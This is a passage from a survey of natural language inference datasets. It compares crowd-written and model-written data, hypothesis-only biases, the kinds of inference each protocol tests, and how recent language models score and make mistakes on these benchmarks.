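The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on each dataset's own validation pairs, first without and then with the premise. The last two columns give transfer scores over the eight SuperGLUE tasks for RoBERTa and for XLNet, a language model with a different design.

| Writing task | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | Transfer, RoBERTa | Transfer, XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
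| Baseline | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edit another sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Contrast (two labels) | 56.9% | 91.6% | 69.2 | 66.3 |
| No entailment data | – | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |

When annotators edited the premise, the hypothesis-only score fell by 17.5 points, to about seven points above the one-third expected from random guessing. The score for models given both sentences fell by only two points. Careless labeling alone can't explain the larger drop, because it would have substantially lowered both scores. The contrast task has only two labels, so its hypothesis-only score of 56.9% should be compared with the 62.4% for a two-label MultiNLI sample of the same size.

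Yet the baseline transferred best for both models. The published averages seem to divide the sum of the eight task scores by nine, which makes each average about a ninth too low but does not change their order.

The size of the baseline's advantage depends on the model. With RoBERTa, the baseline led by 1.9 to 3.0 points. About half of its lead over the paragraph task, and over editing another sentence, came from the pronoun task, on which few of the models beat chance. With XLNet, the lead was only 0.4 to 1.4 points. But the order was the same with both models, with the baseline first and the contrast task last, and scores varied little when the researchers repeated the training. The baseline also did better than the other three-label tasks on GLUE's diagnostic set, which experts wrote, so learning the crowd's habits should help little there.

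The order of the work makes this result more convincing. Annotators did the tasks one after another, and many had received more feedback by the time they reached the new tasks, which should have improved their work on them. Editing didn't save time either, since annotators took three to four minutes per prompt under every protocol.

Bowman and colleagues suggest that an open-ended task encourages a kind of creativity useful for training, and that the clues are a tolerable side effect. They did not test that explanation, but a year later, when linguists supervised crowd workers, the clues again became weaker and the models again did not generalise better.

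### SNLI's instructions, with language models as the writers

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* replaces SNLI's human writers with language models. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions, with a small change to the output format, to four models released in 2023: GPT-4, Llama 2 (the 70-billion-parameter chat version), Mistral 7B and PaLM 2. Each model wrote hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions. The human-written comparison set covered the same captions, so each training set had 133,629 pairs.

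The two researchers then read 300 pairs from each set, 100 per label, and recorded how often they agreed with the intended label. The last column gives the accuracy of a hypothesis-only BERT model.

| Writer | All pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 92.7% | 87% | 95% | 96% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
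| Llama 2 | 89.7% | 73% | 98% | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 70% | 91% | 90% | 86% |
| PaLM 2 | 77.0% | 62% | 90% | 79% | – |

The researchers dropped PaLM 2 because they disagreed with more than a fifth of its labels. Entailment was the weakest label for every writer, human or model, so the dataset's even split among three labels is partly nominal. If the 27% of Llama's entailments that the researchers rejected are really neutral, 9% of the whole dataset is mislabelled.

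GPT-4's labels were about as accurate as the crowd's, but they could be predicted almost perfectly from its hypotheses alone. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in the training set GPT-4 generated, as does "sitting on a bench" in Mistral's. The word "swimming" appears 16,281 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92% of those uses are in contradictions. If it occurs once per hypothesis, about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention swimming. In SNLI, the crowd workers' favourite, "sleeping", accounts for about 3% of the contradictions written for the same captions.

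The word-counting classifier scored over 60% on each of the model-written datasets using only ten words, whereas SNLI's ten most informative words barely improved its score.

The hypotheses that models write share some patterns with those that people write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports scores for every combination of training and test set. A classifier trained on SNLI's human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on SNLI's. A classifier trained on GPT-4's hypotheses scored 65% on SNLI's. GPT-4 seems to use many of the crowd workers' shortcuts more consistently than they do, along with some of its own.

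Some of the clues came from the sample sentences in SNLI's instructions. In Mistral's data, the capitalised word "There", which opens the sample entailment, occurs 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailments. "Couch", from the sample contradiction, occurs 2,330 times, 91% of them in contradictions. In Llama's data, 95% of the uses of "catch", from the sample neutral sentence, are in neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues had suspected that the same examples primed the crowd workers. The models' behaviour doesn't prove that, since language models are known to copy from their prompts, but it shows how much one example can influence a dataset.

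Part of the difference between people and models comes from the procedure each followed. About 2,500 people wrote SNLI, while a single model wrote each of the other datasets. Unlike the models, the crowd workers could ask questions. The models also received each caption separately, so nothing in the prompt showed that they had already written about a swimming pool thousands of times. Proebsting and Poliak tried only one prompt. A prompt that listed the model's earlier answers, or gave different examples each time, might have produced much more varied text.

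### Does this still happen with newer models?

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) ran a small repeat with recent models. They took sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026, so no model they tested could have trained on them. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote one hypothesis per label for each sentence, in two styles. For one style, the models followed MultiNLI's instructions and were shown some of its training pairs. For the other, the instructions ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions.

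Fourteen volunteers labelled the resulting pairs without seeing the intended labels, and agreed with the intended label on 85.6% of them. The researchers kept only pairs on which everyone agreed and that nobody had flagged as faulty, which left 168 in MultiNLI's style and 148 in the other. They then applied a simple hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI.

| Hypotheses | Accuracy without the premise | Contradictions with a negation word |
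|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI itself | 54.3% | – |
| Newer models, MultiNLI's style | 65.5% | 39% |
| Newer models, known clues ruled out | 41.9% | 0% |

The newer models exaggerated the crowd's habits when they imitated MultiNLI, as GPT-4 had with SNLI. But one change to the instructions lowered the score by almost 24 points, with the same writers and source sentences. Bowman and colleagues got a smaller drop when they let people edit the premise.

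A classifier trained on MultiNLI can detect only the clues found in MultiNLI. If the second set of instructions led the models to produce new clues, this test would miss them, and a few hundred pairs are too few to train a classifier to detect them. The comparison is also limited because the hypotheses in the second style are longer and most pairs had only one volunteer's label.

The same study shows what the clues do to a test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from the pairs and asked eight language models for the label. They measured how much of each model's advantage over chance was left:

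*R* = (score without nouns − chance) / (score on the full text − chance).

A model whose accuracy falls from 98% to 75%, with chance at 33.3%, keeps 64% of its advantage over chance. The eight models kept 50% to 75% of theirs on pairs in MultiNLI's style and 37% to 57% on the others, and each kept more on the MultiNLI-style pairs. When the researchers instead deleted everything except nouns and verbs, including words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested this way kept more on the other pairs. A model can therefore still score well on MultiNLI-style pairs when its input no longer shows what the sentences are about.

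However, removing clues did not make the pairs hard. Given the full text, the eight models labelled 93% to 98% of the second set correctly without special training. They could evidently draw these inferences without the clues, and you can't tell from a model's score on pairs in MultiNLI's style whether it used the clues or drew the inference.

Which label is unreliable may depend on the subject matter. For *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), GPT-4 wrote entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses for sentences from mathematical texts, and later labelled 41.4% of its own neutral hypotheses as entailments. With photo captions, entailment was the unreliable label and neutral was almost always correct. A writer can easily add an unstated detail to a caption, such as that two people are friends, but a mathematical statement that looks like an addition may well follow from what is already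 stated.

### WANLI: a model writes and people label

A model can also write pairs without having the last word on their labels. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, built a dataset of 107,885 pairs this way, in four steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and picked out the quarter of the pairs on which its confidence in the right answer had varied most during training. These pairs tend to have fewer obvious clues.
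2. They gave GPT-3 one such pair and four similar ones with the same label, and asked for new pairs of that kind. GPT-3 wrote both the premise and the hypothesis.
3. A filter looked at how much RoBERTa's predictions for each new pair changed from one stage of its training to the next. It kept the half that changed most, with equal numbers for each intended label.
4. Two crowd workers labelled each pair. They could also correct the text or reject the pair.

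The filter in the third step scores a pair *x* by

σ(*x*) = max over labels *y* of the standard deviation of *pₑ*(*y* | *x*),

where *pₑ* is the probability that the model gave to label *y* after stage *e* of training. A pair scores highly if the model kept changing its mind about at least one label.

The examples given to GPT-3 and the pairs kept by the filter were balanced across the three intended labels, but the finished dataset is 37.4% entailment, 47.6% neutral and only 15.0% contradiction. Workers reviewed 118,724 pairs, about 39,600 of them intended as contradictions, and the final dataset has 16,142 contradictions, so at most 41% of the intended contradictions ended up with that label. Liu and colleagues think GPT-3 had difficulty imitating contradictions because it was trained mostly on coherent text, in which a sentence seldom contradicts the one before.

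A quota on the labels writers aim for no longer determines the label proportions once someone else decides the labels. SNLI and MultiNLI also had validators, but they checked only a small part of the data, and the human writers had usually written what they were asked for. WANLI is closer to a judged dataset, because its label proportions depend on how often GPT-3 produced an example that fit the intended label.

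Liu and colleagues balanced the labels and cut MultiNLI to the same size as WANLI. A model that saw only the hypotheses then scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. But a model that saw only the premises scored 42.9% on WANLI. Such a model can't beat chance on MultiNLI, because each premise appears once with every label. A language model wrote WANLI's premises as well as its hypotheses, so the premises can also contain clues. "Not" and "no" are still clues in WANLI, as are words with no obvious connection to a label, such as "second".

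The workers changed only 3.5% of the pairs. The researchers kept this rate low on purpose because, in trials, workers with more freedom to rewrite had brought back the familiar clues. On pairs that neither worker had edited, the two workers' labels agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.60. When the two labels differed, the researchers picked one at random, so chance decided between two defensible readings for some of the 107,885 labels.

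### Does model-written data train better models?

RoBERTa did better on all eight outside test sets after training on WANLI than after training on MultiNLI, which has nearly four times as many pairs. Accuracy rose from 78% to 89% on HANS, which tests for reliance on word overlap, and from 32% to 41% on Adversarial NLI. The smallest gains were just under two points. Adding MultiNLI to WANLI made results worse on most of the tests.

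This doesn't isolate the effect of letting a model write. Liu and colleagues also chose difficult examples for the model to imitate, and filtered the results by how difficult they were for RoBERTa, which they then trained on them, so the improvement could come from the selection. They could not afford to build further datasets that left out one or other of these steps.

Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, used language models instead of people to write and label the pairs. One model wrote texts in 38 genres, from recipes to legal documents. A second, trained on MultiNLI, read each text and wrote a hypothesis followed by a label. The resulting dataset, GNLI, has 684,929 pairs, of which 35.4% are entailments, 33.5% neutral and 31.1% contradictions, although nobody set a quota. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this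 balance to the second model's balanced training data, so MultiNLI's protocol, in which workers wrote one hypothesis for each label, still determines GNLI's proportions.

The labels are less reliable than the balance suggests. Three of the researchers labelled 500 pairs and reached a majority on 490. The model's label matched the majority label on 80.4% of those 490 pairs, and on 89.5% of the 344 where all three researchers agreed.

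GNLI was nevertheless useful for training. Hosseini and colleagues trained three sizes of the language model T5 on different datasets and tested them on TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for testing whether a text is consistent with its source. The scores are average AUCs, where AUC is the chance, in per cent, that a program ranks a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one.

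| Training data | T5 small | T5 large | T5 XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| Adversarial NLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| GNLI | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

GNLI's advantage may come from its variety of genres and lengths. Its size is not the reason, since a GNLI sample as large as MultiNLI did about as well as the full dataset. The advantage is large for the smallest model but disappears for the largest, which does just as well when trained on the three older datasets together. WANLI's lead over MultiNLI is only one or two points here, which supports the suspicion that its larger gains with RoBERTa come partly from a filter built around RoBERTa.

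Neither GNLI nor WANLI improved results on every test. On MultiNLI's test, the largest T5 scored 92.1% when trained on MultiNLI, 91.8% when trained on GNLI and 84.6% when trained on WANLI. On Adversarial NLI, it scored 73.4% when trained on that dataset's training pairs and 57.9% when trained on GNLI. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that each dataset still has its own style, and that models do best when the training and test data share a style.

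### Is writing the best of bad options?

Vania and colleagues describe crowdworker writing as "The Best of Bad Options" in their paper's subtitle. Their evidence and that of Bowman and colleagues support this description fairly well for training data in 2020. With RoBERTa, the strongest model both teams used, neither the two ways of pairing sentences nor the four variations on the writing task gave better results than the unmodified writing task.

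WANLI and GNLI have since done better as training data, at least for models of up to 11 billion parameters and on external test sets. They don't quite overturn the verdict, because WANLI depends on MultiNLI for its examples and GNLI depends on it for training its generator. Vania and colleagues had already suggested generating pairs with GPT-3, and warned that this would still need data written by crowd workers and could add biases that are hard to diagnose. Nobody has yet compared model-written pairs with newly written human ones at the same cost.

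The verdict is much less well supported for datasets used as tests. Vania and colleagues also recommend MultiNLI-style data for evaluation, but their experiments measured what models learned from each dataset, not how well each dataset separates models that draw the inference from models that don't. A clue that reveals the label may do little harm in training if the examples are otherwise varied, but in a test, a model can use it to answer correctly without making the inference.

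Editing the premise looks better than the baseline in that it removed most of what a model could gain without reading the premise. Bowman and colleagues say that their changes may be helpful for future evaluation data, but they collected no test sets and had nobody check the labels, so it is unknown how many of the edited pairs would pass validation. Judged pairs are not necessarily safer. The similar sentences had few of the usual give-away words, but a program could raise its score on a test made from them by counting shared words.

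## Which kinds of inference does each protocol test?

MultiNLI's writers could use any inference that fitted the label, so a model's score on the dataset doesn't show which inferences the model can make. Other datasets build their premises from templates, such as MegaVeridicality's "Someone knew that a particular thing happened". A low score on such a dataset points to one specific weakness, but a model may also fail because it has never seen such odd sentences. Poliak and colleagues accept that their templates lack the variety of natural language because templates let them test one type of reasoning at a time.

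Open writing covers more kinds of inference, but someone has to tag the finished pairs to find out which.

### What MultiNLI's writers produced

Williams and colleagues, who made MultiNLI, used a parser and keyword lists to find certain features in the development pairs of MultiNLI and SNLI. The table gives the share of pairs with each feature and the most common label among the MultiNLI pairs that have it.

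| Feature | SNLI | MultiNLI | Most common label in MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers, such as "all" and "few" | 33% | 63% | Contradiction, 36% |
| Negation | 5% | 31% | Contradiction, 48% |
| Modal verbs, such as "should" | Under 1% | 28% | Entailment, 35% |
| Words that presuppose something, such as "again" | 8% | 22% | Neutral, 34% |
| Belief verbs, such as "know" | Under 1% | 19% | Entailment, 34% |
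| Comparatives and superlatives | 3% | 17% | Neutral, 39% |
| "If" | 4% | 15% | Neutral, 35% |

Both datasets used the same writing task, so these differences probably come mostly from the source texts.

For most features, the three labels are about equally common. The protocol makes this likely because each premise has one hypothesis per label, so a word in the premise occurs about equally often with all three. Only the words that writers chose for their hypotheses can make the labels uneven, as they did with negation.

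These tags show that a word is present, but the label may not depend on it. One MultiNLI premise mentions 8 million in relief for emergency housing, and the hypothesis is that the money was still not enough to solve the problem. The pair contains a negation, but it would be neutral even without the "not", because the premise leaves open whether the money was enough. This may be why the three 2017 models that Williams and colleagues tested scored within about three points of their overall accuracy on pairs with any given tagged feature.

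*TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020) sorted 10,000 MultiNLI pairs by the type of reasoning involved and found that the best models of 2020 were almost perfect on some types, while others remained difficult.

### Which reasoning decides the label in Adversarial NLI

In their later study of Adversarial NLI, Williams and colleagues had an expert tag a type of reasoning only if it helped to decide the label. A pair could have several tags. Tagging the 3,200 development pairs took several hundred hours. The table combines the three rounds of the dataset.

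| What helps to decide the label | Share of all pairs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility or outside facts | 62% | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Basic inferences from word meaning, negation, comparison and so on | 42% | 41% | 29% | 31% |
| Numbers, dates and ages | 32% | 37% | 20% | 43% |
| Word order, implied meaning or wordplay | 28% | 31% | 22% | 48% |
| Who or what a name or pronoun refers to | 27% | 37% | 30% | 33% |

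Each label makes up about a third of these pairs, and the type of reasoning is related to the label. Plausibility or outside facts helped to decide 91% of the neutral pairs, compared with about half of the entailments and 43% of the contradictions.

Part of this link comes from the tagging scheme. Under the first heading, the expert recorded how plausible an event was, which is often all a reader can judge when the passage doesn't settle the question. For example, one passage describes an Indian politician whose brother was a novelist, and the hypothesis is that the brother was both a novelist and a politician. The pair is labeled neutral, and the expert tagged the hypothesis as likely. If a model does badly on pairs of this type, it could be having trouble with common sense or with the neutral label.

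The source text also affects the mix of inferences here. Reasoning about numbers helped to decide the label for 40% of the pairs based on Wikipedia but only 3.5% of those based on fiction. This is partly because all the fiction came from the third round, when the models made mistakes with numbers less often. The basic inferences in the table's second row rose from 31% of pairs in the first round to 50% in the third. Nie and colleagues saw a similar shift when they tagged 500 pairs per round for their original paper, with inferences about word meaning rising from 13% to 31%.

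A second expert tagged 200 of the pairs. The two agreed 92% of the time on the broad types and 75% on finer ones, such as whether an inference depends on an idiom. Williams and colleagues compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, but chance agreement is higher for rare tags. Two people who each give a tag to 10% of pairs at random will agree on 82% of all pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). The tags for broad types therefore look reliable, but those for finer types are doubtful.

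Readers can also reach the same label by different inferences. *LiTEx* (2025) sorts people's explanations for 1,002 SNLI pairs into eight types, with three written explanations for each pair. For one contradiction, one explanation was that people don't wear a sweatshirt and a tank top together, and another was that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. A pair's explanations included more than one type for 78% of entailments, 57% of contradictions and 48% of neutral pairs. Neutral explanations often just pointed out that the premise didn't mention something. A single expert's tags therefore describe one way to reach the label, and a model may use another.

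### One phenomenon at a time

Researchers who build a targeted dataset choose which kind of inference to test before anyone writes a sentence. ADD-1 tests what an added adjective contributes, and CONFER tests what a speaker takes for granted in sentences with "if". FraCaS and the GLUE diagnostic set each cover several phenomena, in groups that researchers can score separately.

Targeted datasets can test distinctions that crowd workers might never think to write about. Poliak and colleagues contrast "Jo didn't remember that she ate", which implies that Jo ate, with "Jo didn't remember to eat", which implies that she didn't. A worker given either sentence could instead write that Jo was hungry. About a fifth of MultiNLI's pairs contain a belief verb, but that count doesn't show how many depend on a distinction like this. MegaVeridicality, by contrast, never specifies what the "particular thing"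 is, so the answer can depend only on the verb and the grammar around it.

### From MultiNLI to the templates

In 2018, Poliak and colleagues tested whether a model trained on open writing could handle such distinctions. They trained InferSent, the 2017 network, on MultiNLI, where it scored 70.2% on genres included in its training data. They tested it on the Diverse NLI Collection without further training, counting both neutral and contradiction as not-entailed. The table also shows scores for a version given only the hypotheses, and for InferSent after training on each phenomenon, with and without training on MultiNLI first.

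| Phenomenon | Majority baseline | MultiNLI only | MultiNLI only, without premises | MultiNLI, then the phenomenon | The phenomenon only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of named entity | 50.0% | 53.0% | 52.6% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| Event factuality | 50.0% | 54.9% | 66.3% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| MegaVeridicality | 66.7% | 55.9% | 46.3% | 85.1% | 86.0% |
| VerbCorner | 50.0% | 45.3% | 41.3% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
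| Relations | 59.5% | 66.8% | 53.0% | 76.1% | 61.9% |
| Puns | 50.0% | 56.0% | 60.6% | 92.5% | 60.4% |
| Sentiment | 50.0% | 56.5% | 50.0% | 83.5% | 50.0% |
| VerbNet | 53.7% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 78.1% | 46.0% |

The MultiNLI model did little better than the majority baseline on most phenomena and worse than it on three. Poliak and colleagues suggest from this that MultiNLI may not test these inferences, although its creators said it covers nearly the full complexity of the language. If they are right, a model can score 70% on MultiNLI without learning to tell whether a reported event happened.

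Another possibility is that the model knew more than it could show, because the templates and the two-label format were unfamiliar. Merging the labels can't itself lower a score, since it only forgives confusions between neutral and contradiction. But the model had also learned from MultiNLI that about a third of pairs are entailed. Suppose that a program answers "entailed" for a share *q* of pairs, regardless of what they say, and that a share *e* really are entailed. Its expected accuracy is

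*qe* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*).

If *q* is one third, this is 50% on a balanced dataset and 55.6% on MegaVeridicality, where *e* is also one third. The model scored 55.9% on MegaVeridicality, so it may have been guessing labels in MultiNLI's proportions. Its score was almost 11 points below the majority baseline, but that isn't evidence that it systematically reversed the inferences.

Patterns learned from MultiNLI also affected the scores. On event factuality, the model scored higher without the premises (66.3%) than with them (54.9%). In MultiNLI, negation often signals a contradiction, so a model that sees only the hypothesis may accept "The event happened" and reject "The event did not happen". That rule works well if most events in the source happened. The same rule would explain the 60.6% on puns.

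The last two columns help distinguish the two readings. On sentiment, InferSent learned nothing from the recast pairs alone but reached 83.5% when it was trained on MultiNLI first. The version without premises stayed at 49.3% even after both kinds of training, so the improvement came from using the content of the reviews. The model had evidently learned something relevant from MultiNLI but couldn't apply it until it had trained on the template. The results for puns show the same pattern.

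Training on MultiNLI first made no difference for event factuality or MegaVeridicality. These results are no evidence that the model learned from MultiNLI to judge whether an event happened, though the recast training sets may have been large enough to make earlier training unnecessary. Unfamiliar templates explain much of the failure on puns and sentiment, but it remains plausible that the model failed to judge whether events happened because it hadn't learned to do so from MultiNLI.

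### How current language models do

A few solved examples in a prompt show a language model the format of a task but are unlikely to teach it a new kind of inference. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families with such prompts. These were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The tests were SNLI, MultiNLI, the third round of Adversarial NLI, HANS and αNLI, in which a model chooses the better of two explanations for a pair of events.

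Without examples, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. A single example improved their scores greatly, and the gains levelled off at about ten examples. One example can hardly teach a model to reason about language, so many of the mistakes made without examples probably came from unfamiliarity with the task and its labels. This supports the second reading of the 2018 results, at least for modern models.

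When given examples, the best models scored 80% to 90% on some of the datasets, but none exceeded 70% on Adversarial NLI. Its development pairs were selected from those that earlier models got wrong, so the low scores don't show how models perform on pairs produced by open writing in general.

Models might also score well on older datasets because they memorized the pairs, which have been online for years. Madaan and colleagues trained two models and found almost no benefit from overlap between the test pairs and the training text. *MorphNLI* (2025) suggests that memorization may still matter. Its method turns the premise into the hypothesis in small steps and judges each step. This helped language models on SICK but not on MultiNLI, perhaps because they had already seen MultiNLI. That evidence is indirect, because MultiNLI's longer and more varied sentences may instead be harder to rewrite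 in small steps.

Results from 2025 and 2026 vary more by model than by protocol:

- **SNLI:** Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 74% to 76% in *MERGE* (2025).
- **MedNLI**, for which doctors wrote hypotheses about patients' records: in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 88.4% without examples, GPT-4.1 88.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 85.2%. When the pairs were in Wolof, GPT-5-mini scored only 33.0%.
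- **Mathematical texts:** ten models scored between 71% and 91% in *Math Natural Language Inference*. A year later, the instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model than most commercial ones, scored 92.2% on the same dataset in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026).

Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores probably understate what the strongest current systems can do. The recent models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested did well even on newly written pairs without the usual clues, so ordinary written pairs in English no longer seem very difficult.

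Models can still make mistakes on some of the inferences that the templates targeted. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) used an entailment model to check what language models had inferred from texts. Given a text in which a man anticipated cold weather on his trip, the entailment model accepted hypotheses that assumed the cold weather had come. The entailment model and the language models also tended to treat accusations and beliefs as facts. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

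### Do mistakes concentrate on neutral?

*FinNLI* (2025) presents pairs based on financial texts, with hypotheses written by GPT-4 and Llama. The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B answered the paper's two test sets combined, 3,304 pairs in all.

| Correct label | Answered "entailment" | Answered "neutral" | Answered "contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Neutral | 41% | 51% | 8% |
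| Contradiction | 3% | 9% | 87% |

Neutral pairs make up 30% of the data but account for 68% of the mistakes. In *Math Natural Language Inference*, too, most models did poorly on neutral pairs and seldom confused entailment with contradiction. Llama 3 labeled only 48% of the neutral pairs correctly and labeled 35% as contradictions, while Claude 3 labeled 85% correctly.

Neutral lies between the other two labels, so a model that is slightly too generous or too strict will make most of its mistakes there. The label also covers several relations. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) counts inferences blocked by the way people use language as one of them. A single score for neutral can't show which of these relations a model gets wrong.

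In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, most of the base Qwen3-4B model's errors on SNLI came from labeling entailments and contradictions as neutral. When it did answer "entailment" or "contradiction", it was usually right.

### Wrong inference or different convention?

Datasets differ in how likely a hypothesis must be, given the premise, to count as entailed, so a model can interpret both sentences correctly and still be marked wrong for using a different cutoff.

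Many of the mistakes on *FinNLI* involve pairs like the one with the premise that a company's general partner will "be economically prudent" and the hypothesis that the partner will prioritise cost-effective decisions. The pair is neutral because being prudent doesn't guarantee that such decisions will be a priority. But many people would consider the hypothesis very likely, which was enough for entailment under the 2005 PASCAL definition.

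Madaan and colleagues found similar cases when they read 40 of the MultiNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong, all of which allowed some difference in interpretation. For example, one premise is "you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit", and its hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, but the model and 31 of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators chose neutral. On all of ChaosNLI's disputed MultiNLI pairs, the model's accuracy was 64.0% with the original labels and 69.7% with the majority of the 100 new votes, so more than five points of its apparent error came from labels that the larger panel rejected.

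Confusing entailment with contradiction is better evidence of a failed inference, since no reasonable cutoff turns one into the other. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* counts these reversals separately for this reason. Such reversals are common on *VakyArth* (2026), which tests figurative and indirect language in Indian languages. By design, 57.5% of its labels are contradictions, many of them for hypotheses that take a figurative remark literally. Four models together labeled 79% of the entailments correctly but only 23% of the contradictions, and they labeled 54% of the contradictions as entailments. The models apparently read the remarks literally, so most of their errors are on contradictions and reflect failed inference.

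When a label depends on implied meaning, it can also be unclear whether the model or the label is wrong. "Larry caused the car to stop" suggests that he stopped it in an unusual way, since the speaker could have said "Larry stopped the car". *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice* (2026) reports that models tend to answer "neutral" to such inferences, and suggests that they can't compare a sentence with one the speaker chose not to use. But the paper acknowledges that its labels come from linguistic theory and that ordinary annotators might disagree with them. The sentence is literally true however Larry stopped the car, so "neutral" is correct if the task is about literal meaning. Without human labels for these pairs, it's hard to say whether the models missed the implication or followed a stricter definition of entailment.
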